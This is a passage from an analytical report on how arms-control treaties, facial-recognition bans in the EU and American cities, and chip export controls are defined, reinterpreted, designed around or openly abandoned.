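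The case for the definition is that none of the five withdrawing states tried to get round it. They could have relabelled a pressure-fused mine as a perimeter alarm, or claimed that it was primarily for vehicles. Instead they gave six months' notice of withdrawal, other governments objected in public, and the rule stayed the same for everyone who remained. By contrast, when Britain announced in 1970 that the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas did not cover CS, it stayed in the Protocol but made its meaning less certain for all the other parties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the five states "legally withdrawing" and Ukraine's "unlawful" suspension.

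The withdrawals also suggest that the permitted weapons were not disguised versions of the banned ones. Members of the mine ban treaty could keep Claymore mines that a soldier sets off with a switch, and Lithuania could have bought BONUS shells without leaving the cluster munitions convention. The governments that withdrew evidently thought such weapons couldn't replace the ones they had given up.

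The treaty's wording only partly explains why these states withdrew openly. A government that wants mines to deter an invasion has to let the invader know about them, so a quiet redefinition would have defeated much of the purpose. Leaving was also easy, requiring only one notice and six months of peace. Bordering Russia did not force the decision, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

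Article 20 may even have hastened the withdrawals. Its drafters wanted to stop members from abandoning the ban during a war, when mines are most tempting. But a government that expects an attack and knows it cannot leave once the fighting starts has a reason to leave while still at peace.

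## Nuclear explosives and missile defence: purpose exemptions and reinterpretation

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a waterworks keep chlorine because its purpose is peaceful. From the late 1950s, American and Soviet engineers made a similar case for using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals. Governments eventually ruled this out by banning the device whatever its purpose. In 1985, the Reagan administration reinterpreted a different ban, announcing that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had never covered some of the tests it now wanted to run.

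### Digging with bombs

The American programme, Project Plowshare, set off 27 nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973. The best known, Sedan, moved about 12 million tonnes of Nevada desert in July 1962 and left a crater nearly 400 metres across. Planners hoped to blast a harbour in Alaska and a new canal through Central America, but cost, fallout and public opposition stopped them. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988. It used them to make a reservoir in Kazakhstan, seal burning gas wells and send out shock waves for mapping rock far underground.

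Nuclear explosives meant for peaceful uses worked the same way as bombs. An inspector can doubt a peaceful explanation for fifty tonnes of nerve agent, because no peaceful purpose needs that much. Inspectors can't use quantity to judge the purpose of nuclear explosives, because one device is enough to dig a crater or destroy a city.

Article II of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, commits members without nuclear weapons not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever the owner intends to use the device for. The treaty uses the same phrase to define a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded such a device before 1967, so a country can't gain that status through a later explosion, whatever it calls the explosion.

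In return, Article V offered members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, without discrimination, under international observation, and at a price that excluded research and development. These countries could pay for an explosion to dig a canal, for example, but could not own the explosive, and none ever took up the offer.

India had refused to join the treaty. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The label mattered because the plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water, and India had agreed to use both only for peaceful purposes. Canada and the United States had each told India beforehand that they would not regard any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but their original agreements didn't say so. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, acknowledged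 in 1997 that the device was a bomb.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries soon began requiring buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive device, because they had learned that "peaceful purposes" left room for argument. India's test is weaker evidence for the treaty's own wording, though, because India, which most wanted the exemption, had never joined it.

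The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extended the same approach from possession to explosions. It prohibits any nuclear weapon test explosion "or any other nuclear explosion", so the nuclear powers also give up peaceful ones. China had wanted an exemption and settled for a clause that lets a future review conference consider one. The conference would have to agree by consensus, so any member could block an exemption. Members would then have to amend the treaty in a way that ruled out any military benefit. The treaty has never entered into force, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

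### How small is an explosion?

The test ban doesn't define "nuclear explosion". Early in the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to keep very small tests, and the United States favoured allowing yields of up to four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT equivalent. In August 1995, President Bill Clinton endorsed a ban with no threshold, known as the zero-yield standard, and the other nuclear powers later accepted it.

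"Zero" here means no self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists may use chemical explosives to squeeze plutonium as long as they don't start one. An experiment that goes even slightly past that point is prohibited, even if the nuclear reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosive around it. Yet in December 2022, an American laboratory used lasers to produce fusion energy equal to about three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT, and the United States regards such experiments as lawful. An energy limit would have been easier to state, but it would have let weapon designers learn from tests just below it.

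Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of breaking the zero-yield standard. In October 2025, President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China denied it. The test-ban organization said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time, but the network is designed to detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes and above.

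The missing definition probably matters less here than the difficulty of detecting tests. Neither Russia nor China has defended itself by arguing that a small explosion is not an explosion, and a test of several hundred tonnes would violate the ban under any definition. But very small tests are hard to rule out, so a government that wants to resume testing can accuse a rival without much risk of being proved wrong.

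### What the missile treaty banned

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each feared that a nationwide defence against its missiles would force it to build more of them. The treaty therefore banned such defences and allowed each side two small sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptor missiles apiece.

The drafters defined a missile defence by its function because technology was likely to change. In the analysis that went to the Senate with the treaty, the Department of State (1972) wrote that Article II covered any "system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", which "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V barred both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms.

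A supplementary text, Agreed Statement D, dealt with future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created one that could replace an interceptor, launcher or radar, the two governments would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty. The stated aim was to enforce Article III, which restricted deployment to permitted land sites.

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to build a nationwide missile shield that would include weapons in orbit. Article V was an obstacle. In October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced a new reading of the treaty, which became known as the broad interpretation.

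| Future technology, such as lasers | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing at fixed sites on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying at fixed sites on land | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |
| Developing and testing in space | Banned | Allowed |
| Deploying in space | Banned | Banned unless both sides amend the treaty |

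### Sofaer's argument

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, made the legal case. He argued that Article II defined missile defences by the three components it listed, so Article V banned only space-based versions of 1972 technology, and only Statement D dealt with anything newer. If the treaty already covered future systems, he said, Statement D would have been redundant. He also argued that its reference to systems being "created" in the future implied that they could be developed and tested.

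Redundancy is Sofaer's best textual argument, but it can be answered. The negotiators settled Statement D before they finished Article III, and it was not redundant then. It also added a distinction between a device that could replace a radar and one that merely assisted it, and it referred to future inventions as "ABM systems", the term used in Article V. The word "currently" is a more serious problem for Sofaer, because it would serve little purpose in a definition limited to the technology of 1972.

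Sofaer relied heavily on the secret negotiating record. Soviet negotiators had indeed resisted limits on unknown technologies for months. They had some reason to, because the Americans would not say which technologies they meant. The United States was secretly researching a land-based laser, and its delegation had orders not to discuss such work.

But the Soviet objections were about deploying new systems at fixed sites. The two sides agreed on mobile and space-based systems in September 1971. The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov proposed replacing an American list ending in "other devices" with a general reference to "ABM systems" and their components. Sidney Graybeal, his American counterpart, asked whether this covered any type of present or future component, and Karpov agreed that it did. That December, the Soviet side suggested introducing the three listed components with "consisting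 of". Raymond Garthoff, another American negotiator, added "currently" so that the definition would cover future systems, and the Soviet delegation accepted the change the next day.

Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant improved radars and faster interceptors. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with "any type", though the notes of these conversations were American and the Soviet Union had never approved them. Of the senior American negotiators, only Paul Nitze endorsed the broad reading, and he had publicly supported the traditional one as recently as May 1985.

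Supporters also argued that the restrictive reading unfairly held the United States to a rule its rival had never accepted. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a study printed in the Congressional Record in May 1987, claimed that the Soviet Union had always considered such testing lawful for itself and began pressing the restrictive reading on Washington only in March 1985. But a Soviet general, Nikolai Chervov, had said publicly in April 1983 that Article V applied to lasers and beam weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, from February 1987, called the broad reading legally correct and said it would make SDI research faster and cheaper. The claim about speed and cost helps explain why the administration wanted the broad reading, but it has no bearing on what the treaty meant.

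### Nunn and the Senate

The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 after mostly public hearings, so anyone could check what officials had told it. In a written answer to a question about lasers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had said that the treaty banned developing them for space-based defence but allowed it for fixed sites on land. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty partly because it would stop the United States from testing a laser in space.

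Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee and was known for caution on defence, reviewed the hearings, the two countries' later conduct and the negotiating record. In March 1987 he accused Sofaer of repeatedly misrepresenting what officials and senators had said in 1972, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reported. Sofaer, who had claimed that the hearings supported him, conceded that his review of them had been inadequate and blamed young lawyers on his staff.

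According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he still maintained that May that the treaty's text and negotiating history "fully justified" the broad reading, even though some officials had implied otherwise to the Senate. The administration argued that officials' explanations to the Senate bound a president only if the officials had clearly intended them and the Senate had generally understood and relied on them. Proving that a hundred senators relied on a particular answer is almost impossible, so this test would have let presidents revise most treaties after the vote.

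That claim turned a dispute about lasers into one about the Senate's powers. Essayists and scholars debated the theory, and The New York Review of Books published an argument that if a president and the Senate had approved different meanings, there might be no joint act to bind the country. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin proposed barring SDI tests that went beyond the traditional reading. After a long Republican filibuster, Congress passed a modified version in the defence bill in late 1987 and renewed similar limits in the following years.

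Nunn also had leverage because Reagan needed the Senate to approve a new treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans* described his warning that he would not support the treaty unless the administration backed down. In 1988 the Senate approved it on the condition that presidents interpret it as Reagan and the Senate both understood it at the time. Changing that interpretation later would require the Senate's consent or a new statute.

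### What stopped the reinterpretation

Article V was about as clear as a treaty provision can be, but its text alone did not stop the Reagan administration from finding an argument for the broad reading and sticking to it. The George H.W. Bush administration reaffirmed that reading in 1989, long after Nunn had refuted the legal case for it. The government formally returned to the traditional reading only in 1993, under Clinton.

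Congress's control of money was the most reliable barrier, since officials who rejected the traditional reading still couldn't spend money on tests that broke it. But Congress did not impose the funding limit until two years after McFarlane's statement. Political pressure stopped the tests first. Within days of the statement, after protests from allies and members of Congress, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that SDI would keep to the traditional reading for the time being. The funding limit later made it much harder to restart the tests.

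That pressure worked because senators could see from the public record that officials had told the Senate one thing in 1972 and the opposite in 1985, without having to understand Soviet negotiating tactics. Britain had faced no comparable obstacle when it excluded CS from the Geneva Protocol in 1970, because a minister could announce the new reading to Parliament without needing its approval.

The administration also had less to gain from the broad reading than it seemed. The space weapons closest to readiness were rockets that would destroy a missile by hitting it. These were interceptor missiles, which the treaty listed by name, so even Nitze thought the broad reading didn't permit testing them. The physicist Ashton Carter, who studied the test programme under a government contract, concluded that SDI could address all its open scientific questions within the traditional limits. Congress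 might have found it harder to insist on those limits if a working laser had been ready to test in orbit.

### Speed limits for missile defence

A quieter dispute concerned defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre defences. The treaty didn't limit these defences, but it prohibited giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles and never defined "strategic". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic in 1972, but by the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. A defence built to stop the Chinese missile might therefore break the treaty.

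The United States proposed to count a defence as a theatre system unless tests had shown that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without ever having been tested against one, and wanted to limit interceptors to 3 kilometres per second.

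In September 1997 they agreed on the following rules:

- **Interceptors up to 3 kilometres per second** comply with the treaty if their test targets fly no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres.
- **Faster interceptors** face the same limits on targets, but each country must still judge for itself whether they comply with the treaty.
- **Space-based interceptors** for theatre defence are banned, including substitutes based on other physical principles.

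The figure of 3 kilometres per second was a dividing line, although some critics misread it as a maximum. It also suited existing plans, since the US Army's most advanced theatre system reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometres per second and the Clinton administration said that all six of its main programmes could continue. The limits on targets were easier to check than an interceptor's potential, but they left Russia's objection largely unanswered. Russia got annual exchanges of information and a promise that theatre defences would not pose a "realistic threat" to its nuclear forces.

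These agreements were closer to honest clarification than Sofaer's reading was, because both governments negotiated them and published the numbers. But the Clinton administration first described them as a clarification that needed no Senate vote, and conceded only under pressure that they changed the treaty. It never submitted them to the Senate, so they never took effect.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. Its exit clause allowed a country to withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that Bush publicly cited the need for defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, and how the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. Like the states that later left the mine treaties, the United States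 stopped arguing about the definition and left openly. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Congress had been able to refuse money for tests that relied on a doubtful reading of the treaty, but it had no comparable power over a president who used the exit clause. Trump's Golden Dome plan, announced in 2025, includes interceptors in space.

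## Facial recognition bans in the European Union and American cities

Live facial recognition compares the faces passing a camera with a watchlist while the people are still nearby. In 2019 San Francisco banned its city departments, including the police, from using any facial recognition. The European Union banned most live use by police from February 2025. Both bans have been under pressure from the people they bind, because many police forces want this technology, whereas few armies had much use for blinding lasers. It also often works with cameras the police already have.

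### What Article 5(1)(h) covers

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act prohibits the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the ban applies only if all of these elements are present.

| Element | Meaning | Example outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Remote identification | Matching people to a database without their active involvement | A phone checking that its owner is holding it |
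| "Real-time" | Capturing and comparing faces at once, or "without significant delay" | Police searching last week's footage |
| Publicly accessible space | Any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if they need a ticket | An office that admits only its staff |
| Law-enforcement purpose | Preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, by the police or on their behalf | A shop looking for shoplifters on its own account |

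Someone could try to evade the ban through any of these elements, and the drafters anticipated some of the attempts. A city can't exempt a square by putting up a sign that calls it private, and police can't exempt a live system by adding a short artificial delay. The European Commission's guidelines treat whether a space is public and whether a system is live as questions of fact. They also note that one device may be able to do both live and later identification, so whether the ban applies depends on how the police use it.

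The Act doesn't specify how many minutes make a delay "significant". The non-binding guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. This fits the purpose of the ban fairly well, because live recognition lets police act against someone who is still there. But it makes the delay needed to avoid the ban depend on the place, since a passenger may leave a station within two minutes and a football fan may stay in a stadium for two hours.

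The Act regulates but doesn't ban facial recognition searches that police run after the fact, which it classifies as high-risk. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. It also requires authorization within 48 hours, except when police are first identifying a suspect from objective facts. However, noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Until then, police searches that fall outside the ban are governed mainly by data protection law and national rules.

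### Three exceptions and an exclusion

The Act lets police use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or finding missing persons;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
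- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

A member state must pass a law allowing some or all of these exceptions before its police can use them. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and limit the search to specifically targeted people and to a defined time and area. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorize each use in advance. If getting prior authorization is "effectively and objectively impossible", police may start without it but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

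These conditions are strict on paper, but the permitted purposes are broader than they first appear. The 16 crimes include murder, terrorism and drug trafficking, and police in any large city investigate drug trafficking every day. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission to the Italian parliament, recommended excluding drug trafficking from live identification for this or a similar reason. A "foreseeable" terrorist attack is also much easier to claim than an "imminent" threat. A government could say that an attack on its main railway stations is always foreseeable. The time limit and the requirement for a specific target stop this exception from covering the stations permanently.

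Article 2(3) also excludes from the whole Act any AI system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. A security agency relying on this exclusion needs no exception, authorization or rights assessment under the Act. If the police use the same cameras to catch robbers, the Act applies. Supporters point out that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, which limited what the drafters could do. The EU's Court of Justice has held, in cases about phone and internet records, that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but someone would have to find out about the surveillance before they could make that argument.

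### How Parliament lost its total ban

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, already combined a ban with three exceptions. In December 2022 the member states' governments agreed a position that kept the exceptions and explicitly excluded national security. By contrast, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove the exceptions and to ban live identification in public places by anyone, including private companies. It also wanted to allow later identification only for serious crimes and with a court's permission.

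Investigate Europe, a cross-border group of journalists, reported in January 2025 on internal records of meetings between the governments' ambassadors. It found that France had led the campaign for the national security exclusion and for more freedom for police, with support from several other governments. France had specific security concerns. Terrorists had killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, and the city was about to host the 2024 Olympics.

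Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after three days of talks. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) describes the deal as keeping the ban as the general rule, with strictly limited exceptions. Parliament won some concessions. The Commission had proposed 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the final text has 16 categories and four years. It also includes the rights assessment and the register. But Parliament gave up the simplest feature of its version, under which nobody would have had to decide whether a particular use qualified.

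### Italy's plan for the entrance gates

Italy used facial recognition on crowds before any law allowed it. According to *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026), the Interior Ministry ran a system at the stadium from 2021. When it was on, cameras at the gates took seven photos of each person entering. The system kept the photos for seven days with the person's name, date of birth and seat number. If someone committed a crime, an operator could upload the suspect's picture and get the closest matches from the whole crowd.

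Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had already rejected a different police system, Sari Real Time. It warned of "indiscriminate mass surveillance", according to Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. Parliament had also suspended the installation and use of facial recognition cameras. Hermes Center (2026), a digital rights group, welcomed an extension of that moratorium until Italy had a comprehensive law. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate that the stadium system complied with privacy rules. On 28 May the Garante demanded that the system be suspended for lack of "an adequate legal basis", and the ministry switched it off the next day.

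The government then set about creating a legal basis. Camera dei Deputati's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) contains the draft decree it sent to parliament in June 2026. Article 8 set out rules for live identification that mostly followed the EU's exceptions. Article 10 dealt with places and events that raised concerns about public order, and its plan was close to what the stadium had been doing:

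1. Cameras would capture the face of everyone who entered, and software would extract biometric data, meaning a mathematical description of the face that can identify its owner.
2. A local database would keep this data for seven days, along with the name and seat number from any ticket.
3. If someone committed or attempted a crime, police could compare an image of the suspect with the database.

The draft allowed police to activate recognition only after an interval long enough that it wouldn't count as "real-time" identification under the AI Act. It didn't specify how long that was, so it only restated the Act's requirement. Suppose a fan throws a flare in the tenth minute and police search the database at half-time. Thirty-five minutes have passed, but the suspect is probably still in the stands. Under the Commission's guidelines, that search might well count as real-time identification,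 while a search the next morning almost certainly wouldn't, even though the cameras would have processed the same faces.

The government argued that collection and recognition were separate stages and that recognition would follow only after an offence. Piantedosi promised "no Big Brother" (Padella, 2026, *AI Act all'italiana*). The draft partly supported him, since it prohibited general or indiscriminate identification, required the police to keep tamper-proof logs for five years, and barred adverse legal decisions based on a match alone. The government could also say that it was using a distinction the EU itself had made, since the Act permits later identification.

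Padella replied that the plan evaded the ban by delaying activation. In its opinion of 14 July, the Garante supported the draft only conditionally and objected more specifically that automatically converting every visitor's face into biometric data "does not comply" with the AI Act. Article 26(10) allows targeted searches for suspects, whereas this system would process everyone in advance in case one of them became a suspect. The Garante also thought the draft defined the places too broadly.

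At the end of July a Commission spokesperson called the AI Act's rule "a clear prohibition" and said the EU did not want AI monitoring "people's daily movements". The statement was a warning, not a legal ruling on Article 10. Brando Benifei, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the Act, said the decree risked allowing mass collection of biometric data, contrary to the spirit of EU law. Nicola Zingaretti, who leads the Italian Democratic Party's members in the Parliament, also objected.

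The submission to the Italian parliament proposed deleting Article 10 partly because it breached a different EU ban, which may be a better argument than the spirit of the law. The AI Act prohibits building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. That ban isn't limited to "real-time" use, so a delay doesn't avoid it. The government could reply that recording people at a gate isn't "scraping", a word that suggests taking images someone else has already collected. Neither reading is absurd, but either way the result is a searchable database of people whom nobody suspects.

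### What the final decree kept

The dispute also divided Italy's governing coalition. Two of its parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, clashed for a week before they compromised, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026). On 4 August the cabinet approved a revised text, with changes mainly to the collection of biometric data in public places (*È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica*, Il Post, 2026). The government published it on 15 September as Legislative Decree 160, and it took effect on 30 September (*Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, NT+ Diritto, 2026).

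Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, confirms that police may link images of faces to ticket data at certain places and events, use facial recognition after a crime, and keep the data for seven days. Press reports before publication described two changes from the draft. The cameras would only take photographs, which software would convert into biometric data once a crime had occurred. A police officer would also need the public prosecutor's authorization for a later search.

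| | Draft of June 2026 | Final decree |
|---|---|---|
| Whose face the cameras capture | Everyone who enters | Everyone who enters |
| When software creates biometric data | On entry | Reportedly only after a crime |
| Link to names on tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Storage | Seven days | Seven days, reportedly longer during an open investigation |
| Who approves a later search | A police officer | Reportedly a public prosecutor |

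Requiring a prosecutor's approval is an improvement, because a police officer can no longer start a search alone. The change to how photographs are processed matters less. Modern software can convert tens of thousands of photographs into biometric data fairly quickly, so police can still find almost anyone who was in the crowd during the past week. The government in effect moved this step from before the crime to after it. The change answered the Garante's objection about biometric data but kept nearly all of the system's function, so it looks a lot like a design-around.

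Italy's safeguards for live identification are weaker for prevention than for investigations. In an investigation, a prosecutor has to ask a judge for authorization. For prevention, noze reports, the prosecutor alone can authorize up to 15 days, with renewals, although some in the coalition wanted to require a judge's approval. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so their approval may satisfy the AI Act's requirement of a "judicial authority". But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to approve access to the data.

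Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* found another gap in the text the cabinet approved. Police who run a live search without valid authorization must delete everything except data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante had asked the government to define that exception by law, but the government only referred to an existing decree on police data. An officer whose request fails could therefore look for another legal basis for keeping the images.

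The system at the Olympic Stadium was still off on 9 September, when Rijtano published her investigation. McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, referred to a "deployment" the day after the decree took effect, but a new legal power doesn't mean that any camera is running. The draft decree gave the Interior Ministry three months to issue technical rules for the entrance cameras. If the final decree kept that deadline, the rules are due at the end of December 2026.

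### Hungary and France

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the assembly law to let police ban Pride marches in the name of child protection. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Parliament also extended police use of facial recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned march.

Attending a march isn't one of the AI Act's 16 serious crimes, so no exception could justify live identification of the participants. Hungary's legal position therefore depended on the system not being "real-time". Police send still images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. Civil liberties groups argued that the institute could do this quickly enough to identify people during the march, and that fear of being identified would keep people at home even if it couldn't. Neither side's position was clearly tested,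 since a very large crowd attended Budapest Pride that June and police later said they would not take action against the participants.

France has stayed further from the prohibited practice. Its 2023 law for the Olympics allowed software to analyse footage from public cameras for eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a crowd surge. The law prohibits facial recognition and other biometric identification in this programme, so Article 5(1)(h) doesn't apply. French police may separately compare a suspect's picture with photographs in a criminal records database, which is identification after the fact rather than in real time.

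Critics, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, regard the Olympic software as a first step because it gets police and the public used to automated analysis of crowds. So far the clearer change has been to the trial's length. Parliament allowed it until March 2025, months after the Games, and the government then sought to extend it to the end of 2027.

### San Francisco's ban and the iPhone

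San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed its ordinance 8 to 1 in May 2019. City departments could not "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information that came from it. The rule on information covered a detective who asked a friend in another police force to run the search. The ban did not distinguish between live and later searches or between minor and serious crimes.

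The ordinance's broad definition also covered city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognizing their owner's face. In late 2019 the supervisors amended the ordinance so that departments could buy devices with built-in facial recognition if they needed the other features and had no good alternative. Staff still weren't allowed to use the face feature and had to type a passcode. This is how an exemption ought to work, because the supervisors passed it in public, it dealt with one harmless product, and it gave the police no new way to identify anyone. The EU avoided the problem by distinguishing identification from verification in its definition.

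The ordinance was less effective against searches by outside agencies. In 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported on a gun case in which police had circulated a suspect's picture, and a regional intelligence centre had run it through facial recognition and sent back a name. The police said they hadn't asked for the search. The ordinance excuses a department that receives such information without requesting it, so an officer can send a picture to many agencies and hope that one of them will run it.

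The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman admitted that the requests had violated the ordinance but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The department had faced no consequences from the city. Police in Austin, Texas, which had its own ban, had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

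The wording held up well here, because the department couldn't argue that a search by another force was lawful. But five known requests in five years may mean that officers mostly obeyed the ban, or that most requests left no record. In March 2024 voters also weakened the oversight around the ban by approving Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy on it to the supervisors.

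### New Orleans and the private network

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising sharply, the city council voted 4 to 2 to relax the ban and let police request searches to identify suspects in violent crimes. A supervisor had to approve each request, specialists at a state intelligence centre ran the search, and a match alone was not enough for an arrest. Police still could not use the technology to watch the public, and they had to report their use of it to the council.

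Politico obtained records from roughly the first year under these rules. Police made 19 requests, and 15 led to a search, nearly all of them for Black suspects. Nine searches produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. These numbers are too small to measure accuracy, but they show a limited exception working much as the council intended, with few searches, each recorded.

Meanwhile, police were getting help from a much more powerful system, a network of private cameras across the city run by Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by a former police officer. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that about 200 of the cameras used facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist. Since early 2023, the system had been sending alerts to officers' phones when it found a match. The Post linked the system to at least 34 arrests, including some for nonviolent offences. Most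 of the arrests did not appear in the reports to the council.

The search had moved to an organization that the council's rules didn't directly bind, and nobody had changed the ordinance or stretched one of its exceptions. The council had specifically prohibited the police from using facial recognition for surveillance. Supporters could say that a private group, like any shopkeeper, is free to watch its own cameras and tell the police what it sees, but that defence is weak once the alerts go automatically to officers who then make arrests. The AI Act is better drafted on this point because it covers activities carried out "on behalf of" the police, though there would still be an argument if a network insisted it was acting independently.

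The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the automatic alerts in April 2025, during the Post's investigation, until she could be sure they complied with the law. That May, ten men escaped from the city's jail. The city's ordinance doesn't apply to the state police, who used Project NOLA's system in the search and recaptured one man soon after its cameras spotted him in the French Quarter. Council members then considered a proposal to let the city's police use live recognition.

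### What police gain, and how often the software is wrong

The jail escape shows why police want exceptions. Officers can't watch every camera in a city for an abducted child or an escaped prisoner, and searching the footage a week later may be too late. Most people would probably support using facial recognition in these cases, but a total ban would prohibit it. Italian police can also argue that without some record of who entered a stadium, they may have a clear picture of an attacker but no name.

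Some evidence suggests that the technology helps. London's police, who operate outside the EU and its ban, reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. They scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities and found lower rates of homicide and other serious violence where police had adopted the technology. But cities that buy such software may differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure, and London's arrest count doesn't show how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

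Small differences in the error rate matter a lot when cameras scan a crowd. Rijtano reports that a manager at an Italian surveillance company told a trade fair in 2026 that his firm's partner had identified 22,000 people at the Olympic Stadium to find five targets. (The company says this was a 2014 test and that it did not identify everyone.) German federal police tested live recognition at a Berlin railway station in 2017 and 2018 and reported false alarms for about 0.1 per cent of passers-by. At that rate, a crowd of 22,000 would produce about 22 false alarms in the search for five people. At London's reported rate, ten such crowds would produce fewer than one false alarm in total. The Berlin and London systems used different watchlists and settings, so technical progress explains only part of the gap, but accuracy has clearly become a weaker argument against live recognition than it was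 when San Francisco passed its ban.

Facial recognition searches of recorded images, which the EU regulates more lightly than live searches, can also do serious harm. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a man using stolen credit cards. Reid, who said he had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail. The search was not live, and a delay long enough to avoid the AI Act's restrictions on live searches would not have helped him.

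## Chip export controls: numerical limits and products built to fit them

Since October 2022, American rules on AI chips have required exporters to get a licence to send China any chip above certain numerical limits. These rules are far more exact than the EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition, which doesn't say how many minutes of delay take a system outside the ban. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, has repeatedly built products that fit just below the American limits.

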